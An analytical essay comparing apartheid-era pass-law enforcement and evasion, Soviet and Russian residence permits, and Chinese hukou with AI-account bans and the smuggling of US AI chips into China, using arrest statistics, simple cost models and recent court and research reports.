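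In *The Cost to Law and Order*, Lucas, a former Supreme Court judge, writes that in the late 1950s an African who walked a few yards from his workplace without his pass book was liable to arrest, even if he had a valid one at home. He writes that the police marched such a man to the station, where he could sign an admission of guilt and pay £2 or £3, a huge sum for him, or spend the night in custody and go before the court. Even Werner Eiselen, who ran the Department of Native Affairs, chided the police for making too many arrests over documents.

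In 1977 the police and the boards referred 167,380 people to aid centres, and officials did not prosecute 88,228 of them, or 52.7 percent. That figure is better treated as an upper bound on the share of mistaken arrests, because people who escaped prosecution were not always allowed to stay. Officials at the centres could send people to a Bantustan without taking them to court, and they sent 32,525 that year. They helped another 20,014 to find jobs, and some of those had presumably had no right to be in town when the police arrested them. Savage's table does not show whether both groups came entirely from the people who escaped prosecution. If they did, 35,689 people remain, or about 21 percent of the referrals.

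It is an upper bound only on the mistakes that officials recognised. Some of the other 79,152 people, whom they sent to court, may have been entitled to be where they were. The courts could not easily find out, because the law required the accused to prove a right to be in town and the hearings were very short. The Black Sash (1978), a women's organisation that ran advice offices for people in trouble over their passes, recorded 70 cases in 110 minutes at the pass court in Langa, Cape Town, on 8 February 1978. That is about 94 seconds each, much of which would have gone on interpreting. Four months later the state replaced the cramped wooden courthouse with a larger one, which *Advice Office reports* (1978) describes as having two courtrooms and plenty of cells. The figures also omit everyone whom the police stopped, questioned and released on the spot.

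Another reason to distrust the 52.7 percent is that senior officials agreed in 1974 to "colour" the aid centres' statistics. According to the published figures, officials declined to prosecute 12 percent of the people referred to them that year. The share rose to 54.8 percent in 1975 and stayed at around half for the rest of the decade. Either a new policy of leniency or a new way of counting could have caused the jump. Parliament heard that 91,631 people avoided prosecution in 1976, but the department's annual report put the number at 109,273. The safest reading is that tens of thousands of arrests a year were mistaken or pointless by the state's own standards.

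On Savage's adjusted figures, the centres account for less than a third of the fall in prosecutions between 1972 and 1981. Prosecutions fell by about 315,000 over that period. When Savage adds back the people whom the centres diverted from court, and those who came to them voluntarily in the years for which he has that number, the fall is still about 225,000.

### Pretoria without the 72-hour limit

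From 1952, an African without residence rights could spend no more than 72 hours in a town looking for work. In February 1980, Koornhof announced that the government would lift this limit in Pretoria as an experiment. Arrests in the city fell from 44,874 in 1979 to 14,325 in 1980. Local authorities disliked the change, and the government abandoned it in mid-1981.

Arrests in South African cities fluctuated widely, so the 68 percent fall needs to be compared with figures from other cities before it is treated as strong evidence that one rule had been producing most of the arrests. Savage's figures for four areas are given below. He calls them arrests in one place and prosecutions in another.

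| Area | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretoria | 46,296 | 44,874 | 14,325 | 19,440 | 19,563 |
| Johannesburg | 55,124 | 21,244 | 37,642 | 40,576 | 47,109 |
| East Rand | 26,365 | 25,625 | 15,073 | 28,938 | 45,764 |
| Bloemfontein | 2,687 | 3,223 | 4,364 | 4,012 | 6,741 |

Johannesburg kept the limit, and its arrests rose by 77 percent in 1980. Arrests across all the major centres except Pretoria rose by 16 percent, so a national easing of enforcement cannot explain what happened in Pretoria.

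Bloemfontein, which Koornhof named as a second experimental area, is an even better comparison. The local authorities had always enforced influx control strictly and appear to have ignored the announcement. Arrests there rose by 35 percent. The announcement alone evidently had no effect, and arrests depended on whether officials changed their practice.

The suspension probably prevented many thousands of arrests, but it would be rash to credit it with all 30,549. Arrests fell by 62 percent in Johannesburg in 1979, while the limit was in force, and by 41 percent on the East Rand in 1980, so a large drop can happen for other reasons. Most of the drop in Pretoria also remained after the city restored the limit. In 1982, a full year under the old rule, it had 19,563 arrests, less than half the number in 1979. Either officials had got out of the habit of enforcing the limit, or something else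 was already reducing arrests there.

Prosecutions also fell during an earlier suspension, when the government of General Smuts ordered the police to stop enforcing the pass laws in the major cities during the Second World War. *At War with the Pass Laws* (Shear, 2013) examines this reform in detail. Savage's figures show an average of 126,700 prosecutions a year from 1942 to 1944, down from 177,900 in 1941. Industry badly needed workers at the time, so the war itself may account for part of the fall.

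The experiment suggests that narrowing a permit rule can help the people caught under it more than improving the checks can. Lifting the 72-hour limit removed the ground for arrests that aid centres had reviewed only after the police made them.

### From the street to the workplace

Administration board officials, most of whom were black, made 35 percent of pass-law arrests in 1979, 50 percent in 1981 and 45 percent in 1982. The police still made most of the arrests in Pretoria, Johannesburg and Durban, but in the other centres board officials were becoming the main enforcers. They tended to look for people in houses and at work. In Soweto, the largest African township, arrests fell from 4,171 in 1975 to one in 1982. Savage suspects that officials were instead catching Soweto's residents at their jobs elsewhere on the Witwatersrand.

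Women made up about a quarter of those arrested in the major centres in 1982. In the Cape Peninsula they were the majority, with 9,715 arrests against 6,297 for men, although men outnumbered women three to one among Africans living there legally. The government was trying particularly hard to prevent African families from settling in the Western Cape, and these arrests were part of that policy, so they should not count as errors.

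The state also penalised employers. *Love thy neighbour* (Duncan, 1978) reports that a 1977 Act doubled the penalties for hiring an African without the board's permission. A first conviction could bring a fine of up to R100 or three months in prison, and a second within two years could bring prison without the option of a fine. In October 1977 two ministers announced that employers would have to appear in court instead of paying an admission-of-guilt fine. The maximum fine for a first offence rose to R500 in 1979, and a bill published in 1980 would have raised it to R5,000.

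Punishment had not deterred workers because they could earn more by working illegally in the city, even if they spent months in jail. The economist Jan Lange calculated, in figures the *Financial Mail* published in 1979, that a person from the Bantustan of Lebowa who worked illegally in Johannesburg for nine months and spent the other three in jail would raise his income by 255 percent. The gain was 170 percent with six months of each, and 85 percent with three months' work and nine in jail. These percentages rise exactly in proportion to the months worked, so Lange seems to have added the city wages to a rural income without subtracting anything the worker gave up by leaving. That makes the 85 percent figure too high, but nine months' work would still bring a gain after almost any correction. Employers had much less at stake. They could usually find somebody else to do the job, and a R500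 fine might easily exceed what they saved by hiring an unregistered worker.

The 1979 increase came with a three-month moratorium during which employers could register their illegal workers. The Black Sash's *The Fuse Burns Shorter* (1980) reports that about 50,000 workers obtained one-year contracts, and describes some who did not. One was a widow who had come to Johannesburg in 1965 and had worked legally until March 1978 and illegally after that. When a new employer tried to register her, the board ordered her to leave within 72 hours, because the moratorium covered only people whose employment over the previous three years had been illegal, and she had worked legally for part of that time.

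Another man had permanent residence rights in Port Elizabeth and had found a job with a large company in Johannesburg and a room in his cousin's house. Koornhof, the minister, had said that people with such rights could now move between towns if they had a job and housing. The board ordered him out anyway. If the minister's statement is taken at face value, this man is about as clear an example of an entitled user as the record offers.

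Three domestic workers who did get registered complained that their employers had cut their wages as soon as the papers came through, and were also deducting the fees the board charged for the earlier illegal period. The registration was valid only for that job, so the women could not leave. When one found a new employer, the board ordered her out.

The Black Sash was campaigning against the pass laws, and these cases come from ten days in one office, so they cannot show how common such treatment was. The Black Sash's prediction that illegal work would disappear looks too strong, because arrests in Johannesburg rose in each of the next three years. The cases are more useful for showing how liability works. An employer risked R500 by keeping an unregistered worker and nothing by dismissing her, however strong her claim to stay.

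Cloud providers and AI companies have a similar incentive. A data-centre operator may break export law by serving a forbidden customer, but loses only the business if it turns away a lawful one. When Anthropic responded to the June 2026 order, for example, its American customers lost access along with the foreigners, even though they were entitled to it. The comparison is limited, because most of the workers South African employers dismissed were people the law was meant to exclude.

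By this time many employers no longer wanted the controls. Greenberg, who interviewed labour officials and mine recruiters in the Bantustans in April 1982, describes how the three main business groups withdrew their support. The South African Agricultural Union had demanded pass laws for decades to keep workers on the farms. As farmers mechanised, they needed fewer people, and regular African employment on white farms fell from 678,500 in the late 1960s to 565,000 in 1979. The union told a government commission that the labour bureaux were "of little value to agriculture".

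The mines had relied on the pass laws and criminal penalties for workers who broke their contracts. Now recruiters found 300 to 500 men at the door each morning for perhaps 50 jobs, and dismantled their old network of agents. Manufacturers had called for looser controls after the protests of 1960 and 1976, and in 1982 their organisations publicly attacked a bill to tighten the controls.

Part of the explanation is that the controls had succeeded. They had helped to confine so many unemployed people to the Bantustans that employers no longer needed the state to deliver workers. The agricultural union still wanted officials to clear black tenants and squatters off the land, but businesses were now facing fines to maintain a system from which they gained less and less.

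### What the checks cost, and who paid

The cost of enforcing the pass laws is hard to isolate because policemen, magistrates and warders also did other work. Lucas could say only that apartheid offences took up "a large portion" of a police budget of more than £11 million in 1953/4. Figures in *South Africa Financing Apartheid* imply that the departments of police, prisons and justice had a combined budget of about R330 million in 1977/8, but that total does not separate pass-law enforcement from other work.

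The best-known broader estimate covers the cost of apartheid as a whole. Savage's *The Cost of Apartheid* attributes a share of each item in the 1985/6 national budget to the policy. It gives a low estimate of R2.89 billion, a middle estimate of R3.92 billion and a high estimate of R5.74 billion.

Savage uses real budget items but assumes the share of each to attribute to apartheid. The shares are 5, 10 or 20 percent for police spending and 20, 30 or 50 percent for prisons, and the tables give no derivation for them. Defence affects the total most, making up about a third of it in every version. Lowering the defence share from the middle estimate to the low one removes R214 million, nearly as much as the whole middle estimate for police, prisons and justice together (R221 million). The table also contains an error in the middle share for defence, which is listed as 33 percent although the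 amount beside it is 30 percent of the budget.

The range of R2.9 to R5.7 billion shows how much the estimate depends on judgement, and we can learn very little about passes from it. It includes the Bantustan governments, the administration of Namibia and subsidies for industries that moved to remote areas. Two items, "residential control" and "repatriation", directly concern influx control. Savage counts both in full, and together they come to about R7 million.

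Applying Savage's shares for police, prisons and justice to the 1977/8 budgets gives a very rough cost of R29 million to R88 million, or about R100 to R310 for each of the 280,000 pass-law prosecutions recorded for 1977. This is probably too high because the shares are meant to cover all apartheid enforcement, but it also leaves out the administration boards and the labour bureaux, which did much of the work. For comparison, a municipal telephone operator whom the Black Sash met in 1979 earned R136 a month.

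None of this includes the losses of the people checked. Savage lists their time in courts and prisons as a separate item, without putting a price on it. If each of the 88,228 people whom aid-centre officials decided not to prosecute in 1977 had lost one day's work, that group alone would have lost about 350 working years, at 250 days a year. Those whom the officials then sent to a Bantustan lost far more. A man imprisoned because he could not pay a fine lost his wages and quite possibly his job, and his family had to manage while he was away.

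Africans also paid part of the state's costs. The government kept the revenue from their poll tax separate and used it to offset the cost of administering them, although the tax never covered all of it. The boards also charged registration fees. After one young man's employer paid the R36.45 in back fees that the board demanded, the board refused to register him. Adding such payments to the state's spending would count the same money twice, so a proper account would need two columns, with fines, fees and taxes as income in one and losses in the other.

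### Banned accounts and appeals

For AI services, the nearest equivalent to the aid-centre figures would be a company's counts of the accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the bans it reverses. These counts are useful, but it is easy to calculate the wrong error rate from them.

Suppose a company bans a million accounts in six months, receives 40,000 appeals and reverses 4,000 bans. The reversals are 10 percent of the appeals and 0.4 percent of the bans, but neither figure is the share of bans that were wrong. The 0.4 percent is closer to a minimum, since it includes only mistakes that somebody appealed and the company admitted. It also depends heavily on what kind of accounts the company bans. If spammers had registered 900,000 of them automatically, nobody would have appealed those bans, and the reversals would be 4 percent of the bans that affected real customers.

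The 10 percent figure has other problems. People who know they broke the rules may be less likely to appeal, in which case the rate among appeals overstates the rate among all bans. A company may also restore an account out of leniency when the ban was correct, which raises the figure further. But a reviewer who sees only the signals that triggered the ban will tend to confirm it, which lowers the figure.

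The aid centres' statistics had faults, but their design was better in this respect because officials reviewed everyone the police brought in, whether or not the person asked. An AI company could come close to this by having people who had no part in the original decisions review a random sample of its bans. A few thousand cases would give a much better estimate of wrongful bans than any number of appeals.

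Total numbers of bans and reversals would not settle the complaints from Anthropic's users with Russian passports either. The man who reported a failed appeal would be counted as a ban that the company had confirmed, whether he had opened his account from Moscow or had done nothing wrong. Testing whether the company was treating a passport as proof of residence would require bans and reversals broken down by the reason for the ban and the country that issued the document.

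Ban counts also leave out people who never got an account. Someone waiting for a replacement driving licence who gives up at the identity check loses access without any ban or appeal. The South African prosecution figures similarly omitted people whom officials turned away without charge. A company that moved its checks to the sign-up page could therefore report fewer bans while refusing more eligible users.

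## Forged, borrowed and bought papers

People whom a permit rule excludes can evade it in several ways. They can go without papers and try to avoid the police, forge or alter a document, use another person's, or obtain a genuine one on false grounds, by bribing the issuing official or arranging a sham marriage, job or address. A safeguard against one of these methods often does nothing against the others. A photograph makes a borrowed passbook harder to use, and a plastic seal makes a passbook harder to alter, but neither helps when a clerk sells genuine passbooks, because those match the register in every detail.

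### Living in town without papers

Many Africans went without papers, and had done so long before the reference book existed. Greenberg cites the general manager of the Crown Reef gold mine, who told an official inquiry in 1897 that 1,030 African workers had deserted in one year, leaving hardly a trace. Some had signed on at other mines and others had gone home. In 1967, when prosecutions were near their peak, a government committee still complained that many Africans managed to stay and work illegally in the towns "for months and even years".

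Some people worked without registration for more than a decade. A woman from near Potgietersrus who came to the Black Sash in late 1979 had started work in Johannesburg in 1963 and had never registered. A man from the Greytown district had worked in the city since 1952, and without registration since 1968, when the government introduced one-year contracts.

People who looked for work lawfully often could not find it. Another visitor to the office had trained as a carpenter in the Bantustan of Qwa Qwa. The labour bureau there had not offered him a job in three years, so he did piecework illegally in Johannesburg. Greenberg's interviews of 1982 suggest that this was common. The bureau at Maluti, in Transkei, went months without a request for workers from Umtata, the capital. When a recruiter from the state steel company did arrive, wanting 300 experienced men, more than a thousand of its former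 employees turned up. An official in Lebowa said that 99.99 percent of the requests he saw were for men, so a woman who waited there for a legal job in town would probably never have got one.

The best-known measure of non-compliance comes from the minister, Koornhof, who stated in August 1981 that 85,436 of an estimated 199,600 Africans in greater Cape Town (43 percent) were there illegally. Savage adds that people generally thought this figure conservative, and that other estimates put the illegal share in some towns at up to half.

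Koornhof's number is oddly exact for a count of people who were avoiding officials, and the total was only an estimate. Cape Town is a poor guide to the rest of the country because the state gave people it classed as Coloured preference for jobs in the Western Cape. A larger share of Africans there would therefore have been illegal even if they had behaved the same as Africans elsewhere. The figure supports little more than a rough estimate that around two in five were illegal in one of the strictest places.

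Many of these people were not newcomers. Police raided squatter camps around Cape Town that same month, and most of the people they caught said they had lived in the city for 10 to 20 years, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive. The government regarded a Mrs Magenukana as a citizen of Transkei, but she had not been there since the year before its independence. Her parents were dead and her brothers lived in Johannesburg. She said she would never go back, however often the authorities ordered her to.

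### From altered papers to second books

Forgery and impersonation were easier before 1953, when officials identified African workers by tax receipts and the numbers on service contracts. Breckenridge describes the "endless confusion" that duplicates and impersonation caused in the labour and revenue offices. Turton, who designed the reference book, complained that each new document was "less a proof of identity and more a scrap of useless paper".

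Officials still worried about forgery after the reference book was introduced. Breckenridge cites a departmental file titled "Forging of Reference Books", with papers from January 1954, ten months after the first books appeared. The title does not indicate how many forgeries there were.

The photograph in the book was the main defence against borrowing. In *Visual Impersonation*, Rizzo (2014) examines how officials used photography to register the population of Transkei and issue reference books there in the 1950s and 1960s. Rizzo argues that the dompas shifted between being an instrument of surveillance and a means for its holders to contest it. The same photograph might serve both purposes. It ties a book to a face, but if a man can get his own picture into another man's book, or be photographed under another man's name, the photograph becomes his best evidence that he is that man.

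The most famous South African case of a borrowed pass comes from *Sizwe Bansi Is Dead*, a 1972 play by Athol Fugard, John Kani and Winston Ntshona. A man whose pass requires him to leave Port Elizabeth takes the passbook of a dead man who had permission to look for work, and a friend swaps the photographs. The play is good evidence that audiences would have found the trick believable, but it cannot show how common it was.

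The harder a book is to alter, the more reason people have to get a second one. The Bureau could not search its unsorted fingerprints for duplicates, so a man with a bad record could give a registration team a new name and get a clean book. Some people ended up with as many as nine. He did not need a forger, and a policeman who examined the book would find nothing wrong with it, because the government had issued it on the basis of a false application.

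This shift from altering documents to deceiving the people who issue them is an inference from how the system worked. Nobody has counted altered papers before 1953 and multiple registrations afterwards, and some of the nine-book cases may have been clerical errors. The inference is still strong, and a debate on another kind of permit supports it.

In May 1977 a government MP, J. T. Albertyn, told Parliament that people had often forged driver's licences and that there had been "a fairly lively black market" in them at one stage (House of Assembly Hansard, 1977). He also described frauds that needed no forgery. Someone refused a licence in one magisterial district might get one in the next, and drivers whose licences a court had suspended got new ones by making false statements in another district. The offices kept separate registers, many of them handwritten, so a clerk had no practical way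 to find out what another office had decided.

Albertyn hoped that a central computerised register, then about 80 percent complete, would end all of this. It could well have stopped people from applying in one district after being refused in another, since any clerk could look up the earlier refusal. But it would help detect forged licences only if police could also check it at the roadside, and it would not expose a licence that a corrupt clerk had entered correctly.

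The South African figure available for officials selling permits is recent and concerns immigration. *SIU probe reveals R16.3 million visa bribery scheme within Home Affairs* (Mahlangu, 2026) reports that the Special Investigating Unit, a state anti-corruption body, found that officials had allegedly sold visas and residence permits for about R16.3 million in bribes. These officials work for a democratic government, and their permits have nothing to do with the pass laws, but like pass-office clerks, they were in a position to sell genuine documents.

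### When evasion pays

A simple model helps to compare these choices. Let G be what a person gains from a year in town if nobody catches them, p the chance that somebody does, L what they lose in that case, and c the price of false papers. The person evades the rule if

G > pL + c

The same sum applies to a company tempted by smuggled chips, with very different numbers.

Lange's 1979 figures for a worker who left Lebowa for an illegal job in Johannesburg supply some of the terms. Each figure comes to about 28.3 percent of a year's income at home for every month worked, so a full year's work would bring 340 percent.

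Percentages that rise in strict proportion to the months worked can be read in two ways. They could be income added to what the household already has, so the family in Lebowa still receives its 100 and the worker's wages come on top. Or they could be the worker's total income as a share of what he would have had at home, so 100 percent means no change.

| Months worked | Months in jail | Lange's figure | Change if it is added income | Change if it is total income |
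|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 255% | +255% | +155% |
| 6 | 6 | 170% | +170% | +70% |
| 3 | 9 | 85% | +85% | −15% |

On the first reading, the worker gains from even a single month of work. On the second, he would need just over three and a half months in a job to do better than at home, so three months' work is a loss.

Everyone who republished the figures took them as added income. The Black Sash called them an "improvement in living standards", and Greenberg wrote that a worker's income would still be 85 percent higher after nine months in jail. Another of Lange's examples suggests they were right. For a worker from Bophuthatswana in Pretoria, the figure was 28.5 percent for three months' work, which scales up to about 85 percent for nine. If these figures were total rather than added income, this worker would lose money even after nine months in a job, and a table meant to show the gains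 from breaking the law would contain a column of losses.

But the first reading is realistic only if the household loses nothing when the worker leaves. That was probably close to true for many families. Greenberg cites a survey of African migrant workers in the Western Cape in which 40 percent had no access to land they could cultivate and half owned no cattle. An unemployed man in such a family earned nothing at home, so the family lost very little when he left. The second reading fits better for a man who gave up a farm job or whose labour brought in the family's maize. Both readings leave out the cost of food and a bed in Johannesburg, and both treat a month in jail as no worse than a month without pay.

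Lange's jail terms were also far harsher than the average illegal resident could expect. Savage reports 13,694 pass-law arrests in the Cape Peninsula in 1981, or about 16 for every 100 of Koornhof's 85,436 illegal residents. At that rate, each arrest would have to lead to a sentence of more than four years for an illegal resident to spend an average of nine months a year in jail.

The rate is only a rough measure of any one person's risk. It is too high because the police arrested some people more than once and others by mistake, and because Koornhof's count was probably too low. But it omits the 3,666 people whom the government deported from Cape Town that year under a different law, and including them would raise it to about 20 in 100.

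If a worker from Lebowa faces a 16 percent chance of arrest each year, and an arrest costs him three months' wages, or 85, his expected penalty is about 14, which is half a month's pay in Johannesburg. On the less favourable reading of Lange, in which the worker gives up his whole income at home, G is 340 − 100 = 240. He therefore ends the year about 226 better off than if he had stayed in Lebowa. Staying would have been the better choice financially only if the state had made arrest far more likely or punishment far more severe.

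This also suggests why so many people did without papers. Perfect false papers could save this worker at most the expected penalty of 14, so he should not pay more than that for them. Once employers refuse to hire anyone without papers, however, he needs them to get the job at all, and he might reasonably pay up to 240. The R500 fine on employers therefore probably made a forged or bought book many times more valuable, while making it harder to live without one. None of the Black Sash's cases from 1979 mentions a forged book, but people who had bought one had little reason to visit an advice office.

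The gain from evasion also depends on the controls. Lange put the gain at 703 percent for a worker from Ciskei who spent nine months working in Pietermaritzburg and three in jail. The Black Sash pointed out that nobody had shown Pietermaritzburg to be a high-wage city, so the figure mainly reflected Ciskei's poverty, which it blamed on the state's practice of dumping "superfluous" people in the territory.

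Savage and Greenberg both argue more generally that tighter controls push unemployed people into the Bantustans, where incomes fall further behind those in the towns, giving more people a reason to break the law. In the model, enforcement raises G as well as p. According to figures Greenberg cites, African wage earners in the towns made 8.3 times as much as those in the countryside by the mid-1970s. By Lange's numbers, the ratio was 9.4 for the worker from Ciskei, 3.4 for the one from Lebowa and only 1.1 for the one from Bophuthatswana, so the pressure varied widely from place to place.

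The argument convincingly explains why enforcement was so expensive. Its prediction that the system had to collapse is less convincing, because a larger G does not help a person who cannot find housing in town or an employer willing to hire them.

### Residence permits in Moscow

Soviet citizens needed a residence permit, the *propiska*, to live in a particular place. According to the European Roma Rights Centre, they also needed it to work, marry, go to school or use social services. Officials almost automatically refused Moscow permits to former prisoners, political dissidents and Roma. Bribery and fake marriages became common ways to get around the rule.

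The Wilson Quarterly's *Soviet Life* (1985) calls the system "beatable" and retells a 1970 story from the newspaper *Izvestiya*. Leonid Kazakevich, from Baku, married a woman named Marina to get a Moscow permit, which cost him a car. To recover his money, he then married Lyuba, Natasha and Margarita in turn, so that each could live legally at his address. After that he arranged marriages for other people and had made thousands of rubles by the time the authorities caught him.

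Kazakevich's trade shows why sham qualifications are so hard to police. Each marriage was legally valid and each permit genuine, so an official who looked at any one case would have seen a husband registering his wife. Detecting the fraud required comparing the applications and noticing how often the same man had married.

The Soviet collapse officially ended the propiska, and Russia's new federal rules were supposed to require only that people tell the authorities where they lived. Human Rights Watch (1997) found that in Moscow the rules still "amount to a licensing system". *Moscow's Registration and Refugee Policy*, a chapter of the same report, reported as many barriers to permanent registration as in Soviet times, even though the city's courts routinely ordered officials to register applicants.

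Moscow had turned registration back into licensing. The black market is fairly good evidence of this, since people rarely pay for forged papers when they can get real ones by filling in a form at the police station.

The prices journalists heard give some idea of what the permits were worth. In the Los Angeles Times' *For Many Russians, the Key to the City*, Gerasimova, a fashion student with a temporary permit, says she would try a sham marriage if she could find the money. The cheapest she had heard of was $1,000 and some drink, to marry an alcoholic, but she worried that he might be hard to find when she wanted a divorce. The Los Angeles Times' *Russians Find Move to Moscow a No-No* reports that some firms charged $100 for temporary registration. One student's hearsay is weak evidence of a market price, but the tenfold difference makes sense, because marriage offered permanent registration,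 while a buyer of temporary papers would have to pay again.

Others followed the South African pattern and bought no papers. Yevgeny Petrenko, from Chukotka in the far north-east, lived with his girlfriend in Moscow for over a year without registering because he feared that registration would reveal he had not done his military service. He practised a Moscow accent and occasionally paid a bribe, so his expected penalty was mostly the small recurring cost of bribes.

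Registration did not always end police stops. The same report describes a man who registered after the police came to his flat on a tip. They still stopped him, often several times a day, presumably because of his dark skin. Registration reduced the cost of each check but not the number of checks, so it was worth less to him than to a white Russian who paid the same fee.

The Moscow Times (2013) reported that firms selling counterfeit registration papers advertised in nearly every metro car. Their customers often did not know where in the city they officially lived. Owners of what Russians call "rubber flats" need no counterfeits. For a fee, they register large numbers of strangers who never move in. As with Kazakevich's wives, each registration looks normal until somebody counts the people registered at the address.

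The authorities responded partly by shifting the risk to landlords, much as South Africa had done with employers. In *Knock, knock*, Loginov describes a Moscow pensioner who let a room to a student from Yaroslavl. She had heard on television that anyone who housed an unregistered person would face a fine of 500,000 roubles. She asked the student not to have friends to stay at weekends and, when the student's mother visited, asked the mother not to answer the door.

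In China, many local governments themselves sold urban household registration (*hukou*) to people from the countryside during the 1980s and 1990s. In the model, p falls to zero for the buyer of an official registration and only the price remains. Selling registration openly also meant that the money went into the local budget instead of to a clerk. But it did not help migrants who could not afford the fee, and it gave local governments a financial reason to keep registration scarce.

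### How many people the controls kept out

People certainly evaded South Africa's residence controls, but such controls can keep very large numbers of people out even when evasion is widespread.

The main evidence, reported by Greenberg, is the economist Charles Simkins's estimate that, under normal circumstances, the share of South Africans living in towns would have risen from 49.6 percent in 1960 to 55.3 percent in 1970 and 56.7 percent in 1980. Instead, it stayed near its 1960 level. By 1980 the urban share was 9.4 percentage points lower than he projected, a difference of 2.7 million people.

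The percentages must refer to the whole population, because 2.7 million is 9.4 percent of about 28.7 million, and there were only about 21 million Africans. Influx control applied to Africans, so nearly all of the missing people were presumably African. Savage, citing Simkins, reports that about 5.6 million Africans lived in towns outside the Bantustans in 1980. If the controls kept out another 2.7 million, they excluded roughly one in three of the Africans who would otherwise have lived there.

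If the minister's figure for Cape Town, 43 percent, had applied to Africans in every town, which is probably too high, about 2.4 million would have been living in the country's towns illegally. Even then, the people the controls kept away would have outnumbered those who evaded them. An observer in Cape Town could roughly count the evaders, but the people kept away were spread over the countryside and did not appear in any police record.

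Simkins's migration estimates show a similar pattern. In the 1950s, towns and cities gained about 356,000 Africans through net migration. In the 1960s, when prosecutions and forced removals were at their height, they lost some 203,000. This reversal came during an economic boom, so it is very hard to explain without attributing much of it to the state.

The figure of 2.7 million is much less certain than the direction of the effect. It depends on a judgement of what would have been normal, and if Simkins's expected share for 1980 were two percentage points too high, the figure would fall by almost 600,000. The estimate also covers everything the state did to keep Africans out of towns, including the housing freeze and the demolition of settlements, so one cannot attribute all of it to the pass.

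Some of the missing people may also have been living in towns that did not count. Savage reports that the urban population of the Bantustans rose from 33,486 in 1960 to 984,271 in 1975. Many of these people travelled every day to jobs in "white" cities, some rising at three in the morning and getting home at eleven at night. They could work in the city but not live there, which was more or less what the government wanted.

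The controls also affected some people much more than others. According to Savage, working-age Africans kept moving into the towns between 1960 and 1980, while the proportion of women there fell and children tended to leave. This is roughly what the model would predict. A man who could earn several times his home income in town had good reason to risk arrest, but a child brought in no wages, needed somewhere to sleep and a place at school, and made the household easier for officials to find.

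## Smuggled chips and resold AI accounts

Evasion of the US chip controls is somewhat easier to measure than evasion of the pass laws was, because researchers can count chips. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI is 90 percent confident that the figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI compute in China.

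The methods resemble those people used to evade residence permits. A chip buyer can name a false end user, often a front company in a third country, or buy through an intermediary who passes the goods on. People who want to use a finished AI model can borrow or rent an identity by using somebody else's account. Inspecting a smuggled chip doesn't expose the fraud, because the chip is genuine and the false information is in the paperwork about who will own it and where it will go.

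### What prosecutors have alleged

In March 2026 federal prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro. They accuse him of masterminding a scheme to send $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that Liaw pleaded not guilty and that Supermicro is not a defendant.

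The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that allegedly went to the sham company. The indictment alleges that most of the servers the company ordered reached China through brokers, but it gives a value for those shipments only for April and May 2025, when $510 million worth allegedly arrived. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same rate, $510 million is about 29,000.

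Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is the other very large case. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000, mostly of the newer Blackwell generation, amount to some 111,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) lists no public charges or court filings as of 1 December. An inventory gap is weaker evidence than an indictment, because the chips could be in storage or at an uncounted site.

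These two cases make up 89 percent of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table of documented diversions, and neither has produced a conviction. The only plea deal Epoch AI cites, in the case against a company called Hao Global, involves 1,776 H100s, or 0.6 percent of the total. Most of the total is therefore based on detailed accounts from prosecutors or journalists.

Smaller cases include both successes and failures. Prosecutors in Florida say that a fake property company shipped 400 older A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia, and that officers disrupted two further attempts. In another case, three men allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in the name of buyers in Thailand. A company's compliance checks stopped that order and a later one for 500 servers. Epoch AI leaves out attempts known to have failed.

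Gerut reports that in the year to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology that went illegally to China. At most about $73 million of that could have concerned AI chips, because $252 million came from Applied Materials for manufacturing equipment and $95 million from a settlement with Cadence over chip-design technology.

### Nvidia's denials

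Nvidia maintained for years that smugglers were not getting its most advanced chips into China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the smuggling before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement.

Nvidia still denies that it knowingly took part in smuggling. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) says he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China or would do so. That could be true even if Epoch AI's highest estimate is right, because it concerns what Nvidia believed when it made each sale. Huang adds that no company can stop smuggling alone.

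The Supermicro allegations fit this defence fairly well. Nvidia's chips went into another company's servers, and that company's customer allegedly sent them on. Megaspeed fits it less well because, according to reports that Epoch AI cites, it bought some of its chips directly from Nvidia. Huang told the senators that he learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed, which was a reason for caution, though not proof of guilt. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after discovering that the company did not want it to look into some of the chips at its data centres.

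Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of having "repeatedly lied" to justify sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). No court has tested that accusation. The Justice Department has also subpoenaed Nvidia, according to sources cited in ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026). A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean that the recipient is accused of a crime.

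### Estimating the chips that nobody caught

Epoch AI estimates the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. It counts chips diverted from lawful supply chains, and it separately estimates how many are on sale inside China. The two figures should roughly agree, since nearly every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold.

The diversion estimate starts from the documented cases and marks them down, because some allegations may be false and some missing chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers arrived. For Megaspeed's chips, it allows for the possibility that none did. It then applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, using a median accuracy of 80 percent. Finally, it divides the result by its estimate of the share of smuggling that journalists and investigators have detected, which has a median of about 25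 percent.

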